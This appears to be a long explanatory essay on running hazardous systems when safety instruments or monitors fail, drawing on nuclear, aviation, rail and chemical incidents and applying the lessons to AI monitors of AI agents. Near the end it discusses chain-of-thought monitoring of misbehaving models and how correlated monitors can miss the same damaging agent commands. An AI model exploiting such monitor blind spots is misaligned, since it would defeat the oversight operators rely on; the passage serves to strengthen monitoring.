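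Rules written for one faulty train may not suit a failure that affects all of them. The Federal Railroad Administration conceded in a proposed rule, *Positive Train Control Systems* (2024), that its existing rules did not adequately cover temporary periods without positive train control, such as a planned shutdown for repairs. On 5 December 2025, two Florida railways, Brightline and Florida East Coast, lost the central servers their train control depends on and had to ask the agency for permission to keep running. The agency granted it the same day, with speed limits and an expiry date, according to its *Brightline Trains Florida's and Florida East Coast Railway's Requests to Operate* (2025). A default set in advance would have avoided the need to negotiate during the outage.

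### Leaving more room

Aircraft can't slow to walking pace, so air traffic controllers who lose their radar increase the distance between aircraft. With radar, controllers commonly keep aircraft at the same height at least 5 nautical miles apart on long-distance routes and 3 near airports. Without it, they use procedural separation, working out where each aircraft is from pilots' reports of position, height and time. The air traffic management manual of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, generally requires 15 minutes between two aircraft on the same track at the same height, or 10 where navigation aids allow frequent checks of position and speed.

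At 480 knots (nautical miles per hour), an aircraft covers 80 nautical miles in 10 minutes, sixteen times the radar minimum of 5. A route that could in principle take an aircraft every 38 seconds at each height can now take one every 10 minutes. The gap has to be large because the controller's information goes out of date between reports. If the second of two aircraft is 20 knots faster than the first, it closes a gap of 5 nautical miles in 15 minutes, perhaps before either pilot reports again, but would need four hours to close a gap of 80.

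The change itself is dangerous, because the aircraft are still at radar distances when the screen goes blank. If two are 5 nautical miles apart at the same height and the second slows by 40 knots, it will take nearly two hours to fall 80 miles behind. Separating them by height is much faster. The normal vertical gap is 1,000 feet in most airspace that airliners use, and an aircraft can climb or descend that far in about a minute. If controllers can't provide that gap at once, the manual allows them to use half of it temporarily, as an emergency measure. They also limit how many more aircraft may enter the area.

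An operator who plans to leave more room during an outage therefore needs a way to create it quickly, or must keep some in reserve while the instrument still works. Turning away new traffic is easier than making room for the aircraft already inside the area, which are the most at risk.

### Continuing by other means

Sometimes a person or another instrument can replace an unavailable instrument. The Peach Bottom nuclear plant has a computer that enforces the order in which operators move control rods at low power, so that no single rod could cause a dangerous power surge by dropping out of the core. If the computer is down, the operator can still follow the prescribed order, but a mistake would go unnoticed. The plant therefore requires a second qualified person to check that the operator follows the order.

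Operators can use this compensatory measure more freely when shutting the reactor down, which takes it towards a safer condition, than when starting it up. If the computer fails during startup, they must stop moving rods unless they have already withdrawn at least 12 or the plant hasn't started up without the computer in the past year. If it fails during shutdown, they can continue with the second person's check alone.

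When pilots can't trust the airspeed indicator, they can disconnect the automatic systems, set the nose angle and engine thrust from memory, and then fine-tune both from a printed table. Together, these settings produce a predictable speed for a given weight, altitude, and flap and landing gear position. The method works because the instruments that measure nose angle and thrust don't depend on the pitot tubes, the forward-facing probes that sense airspeed. A second speed display would be a much worse substitute if its probes were equally prone to icing.

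On 1 June 2009, ice crystals over the Atlantic blocked the pitot tubes that measure airspeed on Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet, and the measured speeds disagreed. According to the 2012 final report of France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, the autopilot then disconnected and the flight controls switched to a mode without their usual protection against stalling, which happens when a wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. The failure of one kind of sensor removed the speed reading, the autopilot and a safeguard together, and left two surprised pilots to fly by hand at night.

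The aircraft had been in steady, level flight, so it would have stayed close to its previous speed if the pilots had held roughly the same nose angle and thrust. The memorised procedure for that height called for climb thrust with the nose 5 degrees up. The pilot at the controls raised the nose beyond 10 degrees, and the aircraft climbed to nearly 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. The false airspeed readings had lasted about a minute at most, but the crew never recovered from the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

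The stall warning added to the confusion. It sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but as the aircraft fell with its nose high, the measured speed dropped below 60 knots. The computers then rejected the wing-angle readings as invalid, and the warning stopped even though the danger was extreme. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back.

A sound substitute for the airspeed reading existed, and other crews had met the same kind of icing and flown out of it, so the accident isn't evidence against such methods. But the BEA found that neither pilot called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure, and that neither had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speeds. It also faulted the industry for not noticing that crews in earlier incidents had repeatedly failed to apply the procedure. Anyone who relies on a manual fallback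 has to make sure that people can tell when to start it and have practised it in conditions like those of the failure.

### When stopping is not the safest choice

An airliner in flight can't use "if in doubt, stop" as its default, because it has to keep flying until it can land. It can immediately enter steady flight at a known nose angle and thrust, but can maintain it only while the fuel lasts. The default therefore has to be a sequence in which the crew first stabilises the aircraft, then works out which instruments to trust, and lands if the problem persists.

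Radioactive material in a nuclear reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. A day later, a reactor with 3,000 megawatts of thermal power still produces about 15 megawatts of heat, roughly half a per cent of full power. Something has to carry that heat away for as long as the fuel remains in the core, so the operator must choose how far to shut down.

In a common type of reactor, hot shutdown means that the chain reaction has stopped but the cooling water is still between roughly 93 and 177 degrees Celsius. In cold shutdown, the water is at 93 degrees or less. US operating rules long required plants to move to cold shutdown when certain safety equipment stayed broken for too long, but this move can add risk. A hot reactor can get rid of its heat through the steam generators, the large heat exchangers that it also uses in normal operation, whereas a cold one depends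 on a separate shutdown cooling system. The plant also has to switch between these cooling methods while some of its equipment is already out of order.

TSTF's *Transmittal of Revised Risk-Informed End State Travelers* (2009) gives the industry's case for stopping at hot shutdown instead. The proposal, TSTF-422, changes 26 standard specifications for reactors designed by Combustion Engineering. It cites past events as evidence that the risk of core damage while entering or using shutdown cooling is "not negligible". An analysis by reactor owners in 2000 compared the two end states and found that the risk in hot shutdown was equal or lower for the equipment in question. The owners had a commercial interest in that result, since the proposal lists shorter outages as its benefit, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviewed the analysis and approved it in 2001.

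The regulator's later objections are as useful as the approval. It asked whether plants would also stay hot after losing a safety function entirely, rather than just one of several ways to perform it. The task force found two specifications where the new rule would have allowed this without a supporting evaluation, and restored cold shutdown for those cases. The best available retreat for a plant in trouble also isn't necessarily a good condition for a healthy plant to enter. In 2009, the regulator asked for another restriction because a plant starting up from cold shutdown could have treated hot shutdown as an approved condition for operating with broken equipment. The revised text forbids entering hot shutdown on that basis during start-up without a proper risk assessment.

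An automated car can stop within seconds, and the danger then comes from the traffic behind it. The industry calls the state such a car should end up in the "minimal risk condition". The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) quotes the definition then used in J3016, the standard vocabulary for automated driving from the engineering body SAE International. J3016 defined it as a condition to which a user or the driving system may bring the vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not be completed. Later definitions are narrower. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), from Britain's standards body, specifies a "stable, stopped condition", and FAME's *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023), an entry in a European vocabulary for automated transport, also requires the vehicle to be stopped.

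A car stopped in a live motorway lane is stable, but another car can still hit it. A driver approaching at 130 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 163 metres to stop. If a bend hides the stopped car until it is 120 metres away, and the next lane is full, the driver hits it at about 80 km/h. Approaching at 60 km/h, the same driver needs only 48 metres and stops well short of the car.

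The difference matters because UN Regulation 157, which governs automated lane-keeping systems, has raised their speed limit from the original 60 km/h to 130 km/h. The amendment that did so, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), also added provisions on changing lanes and on the minimal risk manoeuvre, the action that brings the car to its final stop. It entered into force on 4 January 2023, according to UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023). A car that can change lanes during an emergency may be able to reach the hard shoulder, but changing lanes also requires more from a system that has just suffered a fault.

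Under a more recent proposal for UN guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the car is expected to end up fully stopped with its parking brake on, but how it gets there is expected to vary with the situation and with what the system can do. According to ASN's *Systèmes de transport intelligents*, a national standards body's catalogue entry, the first part of one international standard sets requirements for the two simplest manoeuvres, stopping in a straight line and stopping within the lane.

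A manufacturer could take advantage of that flexibility. If the car can't steer to the shoulder because it was built without a backup steering computer, a stop in the middle lane is the lowest-risk condition it can reach, and the manufacturer might claim to have met the definition. Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) addresses this by splitting the term in two. The "attainable" minimal risk condition allows for the limits of the driving system, the rest of the vehicle and the road. The "expected" condition allows for the vehicle and the road but not for the shortcomings of the driving system. On a road with a clear shoulder and a mechanically sound car, the expected condition would normally be a stop on the shoulder, regardless of what the software can do. SAE International's *J3016* (2021) can't settle which of the two a manufacturer owes the public, because it is meant to describe,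 not to set requirements.

The expected condition is the better test for an operating default, because a designer shouldn't be able to lower the standard by leaving out a backup. The same test applies to a database agent that halts between two linked changes because nobody built a way to undo the first. Where the attainable condition falls short of the expected one, the operator can add the missing backup or keep the system out of places where it would need one. For example, a car that can only stop in its lane may be acceptable on a city street at 30 km/h but not on a motorway.

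## How long operation may continue without the instrument

A second person checking the operator's work, or a lower speed limit, may adequately replace a broken instrument for a day but not for a year. The extra risk builds up throughout the outage, and people who have got used to working without the instrument feel less pressure to repair it. Operators of hazardous equipment therefore often work to an allowed outage time, the longest they may keep operating with a required instrument out of action. US nuclear plants have an unusually detailed system of such limits.

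### Conditions, actions and deadlines

The licence of every US power reactor includes technical specifications, a set of binding operating rules. These rules centre on a list of limiting conditions for operation. *Completion Times*, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) document that uses the same format for a spent-fuel storage cask, defines these conditions as the lowest level of equipment function or performance that safe operation requires.

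Each limiting condition has a table. The first column lists "conditions", the ways the plant may fall short of the limiting condition, such as "one pump inoperable". The next column gives the required action, and the last gives the completion time, which is how long the operators have to carry out that action. When the required action is a repair, "completion time" is a newer name for the allowed outage time.

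The NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications* (2021), the model text for reactors built by Westinghouse, gives the example of a pump that operators must repair within 7 days. If they miss the deadline, they have 6 hours to reach hot standby, in which the reactor is shut down but its cooling water is still hot, and 36 hours to reach cold shutdown. Both periods start together, so a crew that reaches hot standby in 3 hours has 33 hours left to reach cold shutdown. If the pump is working again before the shutdown is complete, they may cancel the shutdown.

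The seven days start when a senior operator determines that the plant no longer meets the requirement, so the crew has the full seven days even if the pump broke unnoticed a month earlier. A second pump failure doesn't restart the seven days. If a second pump fails on the sixth day and the crew repairs the first a few hours later, NRC still counts from the original start and allows at most 24 more hours, which moves the deadline from the seventh day to the eighth.

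### Losing one leak monitor, or all of them

A reactor's cooling water is under high pressure, and a cracked pipe may leak for some time before it bursts, so plants monitor for small leaks. TSTF's *RCS Leakage Detection Instrumentation*, a proposed revision of the model rules for boiling-water reactors, covers up to three kinds of monitor in the chamber around the reactor. One measures how quickly water collects in a sump, a pit in the floor. Another measures radioactivity in the air, carried by either particles or gas. The third, which only some plants have, measures the water that condenses on the air coolers.

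| Monitors out of action | Substitute checks | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Sump monitor | Operators work out the leak rate every 8 hours | 30 days |
| Air radioactivity monitor | Staff analyse an air sample every 12 hours | 30 days, or no limit if the plant has a working cooler monitor |
| All except the gas version of the radioactivity monitor | Staff analyse an air sample and check other signs, such as humidity, every 12 hours | 7 days |
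| All of them | None | Shutdown starts at once |

Operation may continue for only seven days when the gas monitor is the only one left, because it detects a leak by the radioactivity in the escaping water. When the fuel is in good condition, the water may contain too little radioactivity for the monitor to detect a leak of one US gallon (3.8 litres) a minute within an hour. The monitor still counts as working under the rules if it could detect such a leak in water as radioactive as its designers assumed. Because of this weakness, the deadline depends on which monitor is left, not just on how many are working.

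Whether periodic checks can replace a monitor depends on how quickly the danger develops. If a plant samples the air every 12 hours instead of monitoring it continuously, a leak of one gallon a minute that starts just after a sample will release 720 gallons, or about 2,700 litres, before the next one. That is tolerable because plants set their leak limits well below the rate they would expect from a crack about to burst, so there should still be time to shut down. Checking the database agent twice a day would be nearly useless, because a bad deletion does its damage at once and the check would find it only afterwards.

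TSTF justifies the 30-day limit by citing operating experience and the monitors that still work. This is a judgement, and the proposal gives no calculation to show why the limit should be 30 days instead of 20 or 40.

If every monitor is out, operators must immediately turn to limiting condition 3.0.3 (LCO 3.0.3), the general shutdown rule, which also covers any failure for which the specifications provide no action. Operators have one hour to prepare. A pressurised-water reactor must be in hot standby within 7 hours, hot shutdown within 13 and cold shutdown within 37, all counted from the start of that hour. A boiling-water reactor has the same deadlines for hot and cold shutdown.

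Under the original rule, as NRC worded it in 1980, a plant had one hour to reach hot standby, another 6 to reach hot shutdown and a further 30 to reach cold shutdown. The total was also 37 hours, so the modern rule allows more time for the first step without delaying the last. A hurried shutdown can itself strain the plant, and even where the Westinghouse rules call for action "immediately", NRC explains that operators should proceed "without delay and in a controlled manner".

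Individual licences vary slightly. NRC's *RCS Leakage Detection Instrumentation*, a page from the licence for Brunswick Unit 2, doesn't refer to LCO 3.0.3. If all the leak monitors fail, the plant has 12 hours to reach hot shutdown and 36 to reach cold shutdown, the same as if a 30-day repair period had run out. The plant therefore loses the 30 days for repairs, but the operators still have time for an orderly shutdown.

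### Calculating the limit from the added risk

Plants that want a longer completion time can support their request with a risk calculation. The method appears in NRC's *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2011), better known as Regulatory Guide 1.177. It relies on a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that combines the failure rates of a plant's equipment to estimate how often an accident would damage the reactor core. The owner runs the model with the equipment in service as usual and again with it out of action, and then calculates

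added probability of core damage = (rate with the equipment out − normal rate) × length of the outage.

The NRC considers the added risk of a single outage small if this probability is below 10⁻⁶, or one in a million. A second guideline, 10⁻⁷, applies to accidents that also cause a large early release of radioactive material.

Suppose that the normal rate of core damage is 1 × 10⁻⁵ a year (once in 100,000 years) and that it rises to 5 × 10⁻⁵ while a certain pump is out. The longest outage T that stays within the guideline satisfies

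(5 × 10⁻⁵ − 1 × 10⁻⁵) × T = 10⁻⁶,

which gives T = 0.025 years, or about nine days. The next table repeats the calculation for other equipment at the same plant.

| Yearly rate of core damage with the equipment out | Increase over the normal rate | Longest outage within the guideline |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 36 days |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 9 days |
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 9 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 days |
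| 1 × 10⁻³ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 9 hours |

Plants normally choose from standard periods such as 72 hours, 7 days and 14 days, so they would round nine days down to seven. Unlike the break-even formula for outages, this formula does not allow more time for a more profitable reactor.

A plant that needs more time on a single occasion may add as much as 10⁻⁵ of risk, ten times the usual guideline, if it takes effective compensatory measures. In the example, that would extend nine days to about three months. Such measures might include testing the backup equipment before the outage starts or postponing other maintenance. The guide warns against relying on them too heavily. It also accepts a description of their benefit in words if no one has quantified it, which seems lenient for a tenfold increase.

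These figures come from the 2011 revision of the guide. NRC's *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (January 2021) announced Revision 2, and a plant making a new request should use the figures in that revision.

### How far to trust the calculation

The formula uses the difference between two estimated rates, so its result can be wrong even when the ratio between them is right. NRC argues that errors matter less here than in most uses of a risk model, because a longer outage exposes the plant to more of a familiar risk and rarely creates a new one. Most errors therefore affect both rates in much the same way, which is a good reason to trust the ratio, five to one in the example. But if both rates are really ten times higher than the model estimates, the difference is too, and the time limit should have been 22 hours instead of nine days.

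Reactor owners at least have long records of how often pumps and valves fail, but few companies that use AI agents have comparable records. If a company's estimate of the harm from an outage could be ten times too high or too low, and it calculates a limit of nine days, the correct limit could be anywhere from 22 hours to three months. In that case, it would be more honest for the company to set a fixed limit based on judgement, provided nobody presents it as a calculation.

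The right limit also depends on why the equipment is out of service. If technicians have taken a healthy pump apart to clean it, its twin is probably fine. If the pump failed because of bad oil, its twin may contain the same oil and be about to fail. Under the guide, plants should be able to distinguish the two cases in their models. The same applies to a company that runs two AI monitors on the same cloud service. A planned update to one gives little information about the other, but an unexplained crash is a reason to allow less time.

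The calculation also often leaves out the risk of shutting down, so a plant may reasonably ask for more time if shutting down would be riskier than continuing to operate. But under an NRC condition that would be useful well beyond reactors, an owner whose alternatives are all unacceptably risky should look for ways to reduce the risk, rather than use the risk of one option to justify another.

For these reasons, the NRC won't consider a request that rests on the risk model alone. The owner must also show that the plant keeps several independent layers of protection, partly to guard against failures that no model includes because nobody has thought of them.

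### Broken equipment on aircraft

An airline's minimum equipment list names the items that may be out of order when an aircraft departs and the conditions that apply. For example, an airliner can leave with a broken weather radar if no thunderstorms are forecast on its route. The airline keeps the aircraft away from the danger the radar would have detected instead of replacing the radar first.

In the United States, each item on the list has one of four repair categories.

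| Category | Time allowed for repair, not counting the day someone records the fault |
|---|---|
| A | Whatever the list specifies for that item |
| B | 3 calendar days |
| C | 10 calendar days |
| D | 120 calendar days |

If a pilot records a category B fault on a Monday, the airline has until midnight on Thursday to fix it. If an item affects airworthiness and isn't on the minimum equipment list, it has to work before the aircraft can leave. As under LCO 3.0.3, an unforeseen failure leads to the cautious outcome.

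The problem is easier for aircraft because the list applies before take-off, when the safe state is to stay at the gate. Refusing to depart may cost a lot of money but endangers nobody, so the rules, unlike those for reactors, don't need to allow for the risk of stopping. Separate procedures cover faults that appear in flight.

With these categories, airlines don't have to calculate the risk of each fault, so the list is quick to use at a departure gate. A list of single items can't cover every combination, though, so the airline's staff have to recognise for themselves when two faults that are acceptable alone would be dangerous together.

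### When permitted outages add up

A plant can stay within the limit for each outage and still become much riskier. Suppose the pump in the earlier example fails ten times in a year and is out for nine days each time. Each outage adds about 10⁻⁶ to the probability of core damage, which satisfies the guideline. Together they add about 10⁻⁵, which doubles the plant's risk of core damage for the year. As NRC acknowledges, technical specifications don't usually limit how often a plant may enter the same condition.

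For a permanent change, the owner must therefore also estimate the effect on the plant's average yearly risk and compare it with the guidelines in a companion document. Nobody yet has data on how a plant behaves under the longer limit, so the usual assumption is that the equipment will fail as often as before. This could be too pessimistic if crews with more time make better repairs, or too optimistic if they schedule more work while the reactor is running.

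Overlapping outages can be worse. If two pumps back each other up, the core-damage rate might be 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year with either one out and 1 × 10⁻³ with both out. Two days with both out would then add 5.4 × 10⁻⁶ to the probability of core damage, more than five times the guideline for a single outage. Longer limits make such overlaps more likely. Because overlaps are still rare, they hardly affect the yearly average, which can look reassuring even when the risk is very high on a few days.

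A plant could meet every repair deadline and still never have all its equipment working. Suppose it has seven days to repair system X and three to repair system Y. X fails, and Y fails on the sixth day. The crew repairs X that evening, with most of Y's three days left. If X fails again before Y is repaired, a new seven-day period begins for X. NRC gives an example with these limits and concedes that operation "could continue indefinitely" in this way. It therefore requires plants to cap the total time for any unbroken series of such failures.

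### When limits become negotiable

Limits can also grow longer over the years. The NRC has granted changes based on risk calculations since the mid-1980s, and most proposals have sought longer completion times or less frequent tests. One justification the NRC accepts is that a repair takes longer than the current limit allows. Owners ask for changes when a limit is inconvenient, and they have little reason to ask for a shorter one.

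Operators can also request one-off relief from a time limit. The reactor operator DEC asked NRC not to enforce a 72-hour limit on a cooling-water system, arguing that this would avoid "an unnecessary plant transient", meaning the disturbance of a shutdown. The argument may well have been right, but almost any plant near its deadline could make it, since every shutdown disturbs the plant. One request doesn't show that such relief is routine. NRC has also accepted delays of up to 24 hours in completing an overdue equipment test when the allowed outage time is shorter than that. US airlines can get standing permission to extend each category B or C repair deadline once, but they must report each extension.

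Some flexibility is sensible, because a rigid deadline can force a rushed repair or a needless shutdown. But staff may come to treat the deadline as negotiable. It helps if whoever wants an extension has to justify it to someone who doesn't benefit from it, and if the limit can be shortened again after poor performance. Under US rules, the NRC decides on extension requests, and when equipment performs badly after an extension, the owner must review the change and may have to shorten the completion time.

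### Tolerated outages at Bhopal

The pesticide plant at Bhopal in India, owned by a subsidiary of the US company Union Carbide, is a grim example of outages with no effective limit. The plant stored methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic liquid that reacts violently with water. A refrigeration unit could keep the liquid cold to slow any reaction. If gas escaped from a tank, a scrubber could neutralise it with caustic soda and a flare tower could burn it.

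On the night of 2 December 1984, the refrigeration had been off since June, the scrubber was on standby, and workers had disconnected the flare tower to replace a corroded pipe. Without refrigeration, the liquid was normally warmer than the tank alarm's set temperature, so the alarm could no longer warn of a reaction. Water then entered a tank holding about 40 tonnes of the chemical, and a cloud of gas spread over the city. The state government attributed 3,787 deaths to the gas, and other estimates are several times higher.

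Union Carbide blamed sabotage for the water that entered the tank at Bhopal, and others blamed careless pipe-washing, but the safeguards were out of action in either case. Repairing all of them might not have prevented the disaster, because the release was far larger than the scrubber and flare tower could handle. Refrigeration would probably have helped more, by slowing the reaction and giving the staff time to respond.

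An allowed outage time would have helped mainly by requiring action when it expired. If a rule had required the plant to empty its tanks after, say, a week without refrigeration, there would have been no 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate to release in December. The plant had stopped making the chemical some weeks earlier, which may have made restoring the idle safeguards seem less urgent. But the danger came from the stored liquid, so stopping production had not brought the plant to a safe state.

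### Managing the combination

Bhopal's safeguards were supposed to back each other up, so limiting how long each could be out of service would not have been enough. Someone also had to assess what the plant could withstand with several out at once. US reactor owners do this through configuration risk management, which assesses the specific combination of equipment that is out of service.

Before a plant gets a longer completion time, the NRC expects its owner to look for dangerous combinations and restrict them. If one emergency generator is out, for example, the owner might forbid maintenance on the other and postpone the work when storms are likely. Nobody can list every dangerous combination in advance, so the plant also needs a continuing programme in which staff assess the combined risk before taking equipment out for planned work, and again if something else fails. They can use the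 full risk model or a simpler table of combinations prepared from it. The programme must cover all equipment in the risk model and anything else that is highly important to safety.

Some plants recalculate the completion time as conditions change. Under the Westinghouse rules, a plant with an approved programme can replace a standard seven-day limit with a calculated one of up to 30 days. After an unexpected failure, the NRC gives it at most 12 hours to work out the new limit. Suppose the calculation first allows 20 days, but on the twelfth day a second failure cuts this to 10. The new limit has already passed, so the operators must begin to shut down unless they can repair the first fault. Unlike a fixed limit, the calculated one allows more time when the rest of the plant's equipment is working and less when other safeguards fail.

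The 30-day cap applies no matter how low the calculated risk is. This seems wise, because a very low figure may reflect a gap in the model, and without a cap a plant could leave the equipment broken for years. The programme also depends on staff entering every outage correctly. If an instrument has failed unnoticed, the calculation treats it as working and allows other equipment to stay out of service too long.

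## Failures that nobody notices

A time limit or fallback can start only when somebody knows that the instrument is not working. In May 2005, technicians at Waterford 3, a nuclear reactor in Louisiana, tested six flow switches that help detect leaks by measuring the water that condenses on air coolers. Each switch should have responded to a flow of one US gallon a minute, but five did not. Engineers later concluded that none of the switches had met the requirement before that year's refuelling.

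Since August 2004, the plant's rules had required operators without a working flow switch to check another leak monitor every 8 hours or calculate the balance of the reactor's cooling water every 24 hours, and to shut down if they did neither. According to *Licensee Event Report 2005-002-00* (2005), which the plant's owner, Entergy, sent to the regulator, operators missed these steps during certain periods because nobody had realised that the switches were inadequate. Entergy judged the danger negligible because at least one other required leak-detection system was always working, and the switches would still have responded to a flow of 4.4 gallons a minute. That argument is reasonable, but the other instruments provided the protection, and the rule for lost switches added none during those periods.

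### How long a hidden fault lasts

Some faults come to light only when staff deliberately check that an instrument can do its job, which engineers call a proof test. Suppose an instrument fails silently at a rate of λ per hour, and staff test it every T hours and repair any fault they find. The chance of a failure between two tests is about λT. Since the failure is as likely to come early in the interval as late, it lasts T/2 hours on average before the next test. The fraction of time for which the instrument is out of action is therefore

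average unavailability ≈ λT × (T/2) / T = λT/2.

For an instrument that fails 2 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour and is tested once a year (every 8,760 hours), this gives about 0.9 per cent. That average comes from rare but long outages. About 1 such instrument in 57 fails in a given year, and it then stays out of action for six months on average.

The approximation works only when λT is small. The exact expression is 1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT). An AI monitor might fail silently much more often than a pressure gauge, because people keep changing the software around it. The last column of the table shows the result if a monitor fails silently once every 1,000 hours.

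| Time between tests | Unavailability at 2 × 10⁻⁶ failures an hour | Unavailability at 1 × 10⁻³ failures an hour |
|---|---|---|
| A year | 0.9% | 89% |
| A month | 0.07% | 29% |
| A week | 0.02% | 8% |
| A day | 0.002% | 1.2% |

These figures assume that the test finds every fault. Before 2005, Waterford's technicians tested the flow switches by sending an unspecified amount of water down the drain line, which would reveal a dead switch but not an insensitive one. If a yearly test finds 90 per cent of faults and the rest remain for the instrument's 20-year life, average unavailability rises from 0.9 to about 2.5 per cent, and the faults that the test can't find account for more than two-thirds of it. Monthly tests would miss the same faults, so improving the test would help more than running it more often.

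### The train that disappeared

Washington's Metro detects trains with a version of the track circuit used on other railways. A transmitter sends a signal through the rails to a receiver. A train or a cut wire stops the signal, and the system then treats the track as occupied.

In June 2009, technicians replaced part of a train-detection circuit near Fort Totten station and had to raise the transmitter's power from 30 to 55 per cent to make the circuit work. This strengthened a stray signal that reached the receiver through the equipment racks instead of the rails. The receiver responded to it as if it were the real signal, so the track appeared empty even with a train on it. *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (US National Transportation Safety Board, 2010) found that the circuit failed to detect almost every train for the next five days.

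The system sent no speed commands to a train it couldn't detect, but most trains presumably had enough momentum to roll on to the next circuit, where the system detected them again. On 22 June, a train following closely behind another entered the faulty stretch slowly and stopped inside it. The system then commanded the next train behind it to accelerate to 55 miles per hour. That train's operator used the emergency brake too late to prevent a collision. She and eight other people on her train died, and emergency services took 52 people to hospital.

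A heartbeat, a regular signal like the daily test alarm companies use, would not have helped here because the receiver was running and connected.

Technicians can learn more by giving an instrument a known input and checking its response. On a railway, they lay a metal shunt across the rails to imitate a train. After the collision, investigators did this at three points on the faulty circuit. The system detected the shunt reliably at the transmitter end, only sometimes at the receiver end, and never in the middle. A technician who tested only the transmitter end would have passed the circuit. The Metro had introduced a better test after a similar fault caused two near-collisions at another station in 2005, but none of the technicians the NTSB interviewed knew about it.

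The timing of tests matters too. The λT/2 formula assumes that faults arrive at a steady rate, but this one began with maintenance work. A yearly test would have found it after about six months on average, while a proper test right after the work would have found it at once. Similarly, a company that updates an AI monitor, or the agent it watches, should test the monitor before relying on it again.

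Comparing instruments could also have exposed the fault. If a train enters a stretch of track and doesn't come out, it must still be there. The software that set train speeds didn't use trains' previous positions, so it couldn't make this comparison. The control centre's software did raise an alarm when a circuit seemed to have missed a train. But it raised about 3,000 of these alarms a week, plus 5,000 for circuits that reported trains where there were none, or one alarm every 76 seconds. The display returned to normal without anyone having to acknowledge the alarm, so a fault the system had reported could still go unnoticed. The NTSB concluded that controllers couldn't have been expected to see the collision coming.

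### Two safeguards, both out of action

At Buncefield, an oil depot in Hemel Hempstead, England, Tank 912 had two protections against overfilling. A gauge showed the fuel level and sounded alarms as it rose, and a separate switch was meant to stop the flow if the level rose too far. On 11 December 2005, the gauge stuck at 3:05 am while petrol was still flowing in, and the switch didn't work either. The tank had begun to overflow by 5:37, and the vapour exploded shortly after 6:00. More than 40 people were injured, though nobody died, and the fire burned for five days.

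*Buncefield*, by the COMAH Competent Authority, the British regulators of major industrial hazards, traces both failures back well before that night. The gauge had stuck 14 times in just over three months. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and they didn't always record the fault, so the operations manager didn't know how often it stuck.

The switch had a test lever, which a padlock was meant to hold in the working position after each test. The maintenance contractor thought the padlock was only for preventing tampering and didn't fit it, so after a test the lever could remain in, or drop into, a position that disabled the switch. The λT/2 formula leaves out failures caused by testing. If 1 test in 50 disables an instrument until the next test, unavailability rises by 2 percentage points however often staff test. After each test, staff need to confirm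 that they have returned the instrument to its working state.

Comparing the gauge reading with the incoming flow would have shown that something was wrong. The tank held 6,000 cubic metres, and petrol was arriving at 550 cubic metres an hour for much of the night, so the level should have risen by about 9 per cent of capacity every hour. An alarm after 15 minutes without movement would have left more than two hours to stop the flow. But the supervisors had no direct reading of the flow in that pipeline, and accounts differ on whether the gauge system could have raised such an alarm. The British regulators attribute this ability to later versions. According to an account published by the European Commission, the installed system could compare expected and actual movement, but staff hadn't set this up correctly for Tank 912.

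Having two protections also gave people false confidence in each one. The gauge was unreliable and the switch was disabled, and the COMAH Competent Authority points out that each fault made the depot depend more on the other device. One contractor maintained the gauge and had installed the switch. The devices failed in different ways, but the same poor maintenance and supervision allowed both faults to continue.

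### When two monitors count as nearly one

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause disables several safeguards. In Washington, the controllers' screens used the same track data as the automatic protection, so the controllers couldn't see the missing train either.

Suppose each monitor is down 1 per cent of the time. A certain share of its outages come from a cause that disables every similar monitor at once, and the rest are independent.

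| Share of outages with a common cause | Time with both of two monitors out | Time with all of three monitors out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10% | About 1 in 900 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | About 1 in 200 | About 1 in 200 |
| All | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

If half the outages have a common cause, the second monitor only halves the time without protection, and the third adds almost nothing. Even if the share is 10 per cent, a pair leaves the system unprotected for about eleven times as long as it would if the monitors failed independently. Staggering the tests helps somewhat. If staff test each of two monitors once a year, six months apart, they will find a shared fault after three months on average instead of six, provided that whoever finds it in one monitor checks the other.

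AI monitors may be especially prone to this problem, because many of them are language models that check the work of other language models. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) showed that one model could detect another's misbehaviour by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. But if the two models were trained in similar ways, they may make similar mistakes. For example, a database agent may have learned that accounts with no recent orders are safe to delete. A monitor based on the same model might agree and approve the deletions that the agent gets wrong, even if it has an excellent record on other commands.

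Before paying for two monitors, a company can measure how often they miss the same commands. Suppose it tests both on the same 1,000 commands known to be damaging, and each misses 100. If their errors were independent, about 10 commands would get past both. If 80 get past both, the second monitor catches only 20 of the 100 that the first missed. The test should include mistakes the agent has made, since these are the most likely to expose a weakness that the agent and its monitors share.

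A cruder monitor of a different kind may be a better backup. A short program that refuses any command deleting more than 100 rows will block some harmless work and miss small deletions, but it will still block a large deletion that comes with a plausible reason.

### A monitor that still works but detects less

In January 2011, staff at the Oconee nuclear plant in South Carolina found that a radioactivity monitor might not detect a leak of one gallon a minute within the required hour. The monitor was working, but better fuel and cleaner cooling water had reduced the radioactivity that a leak would release. Staff had also set the alarm at the highest normal reading on record plus the increase they expected from a leak, which was too high when background radioactivity was low.

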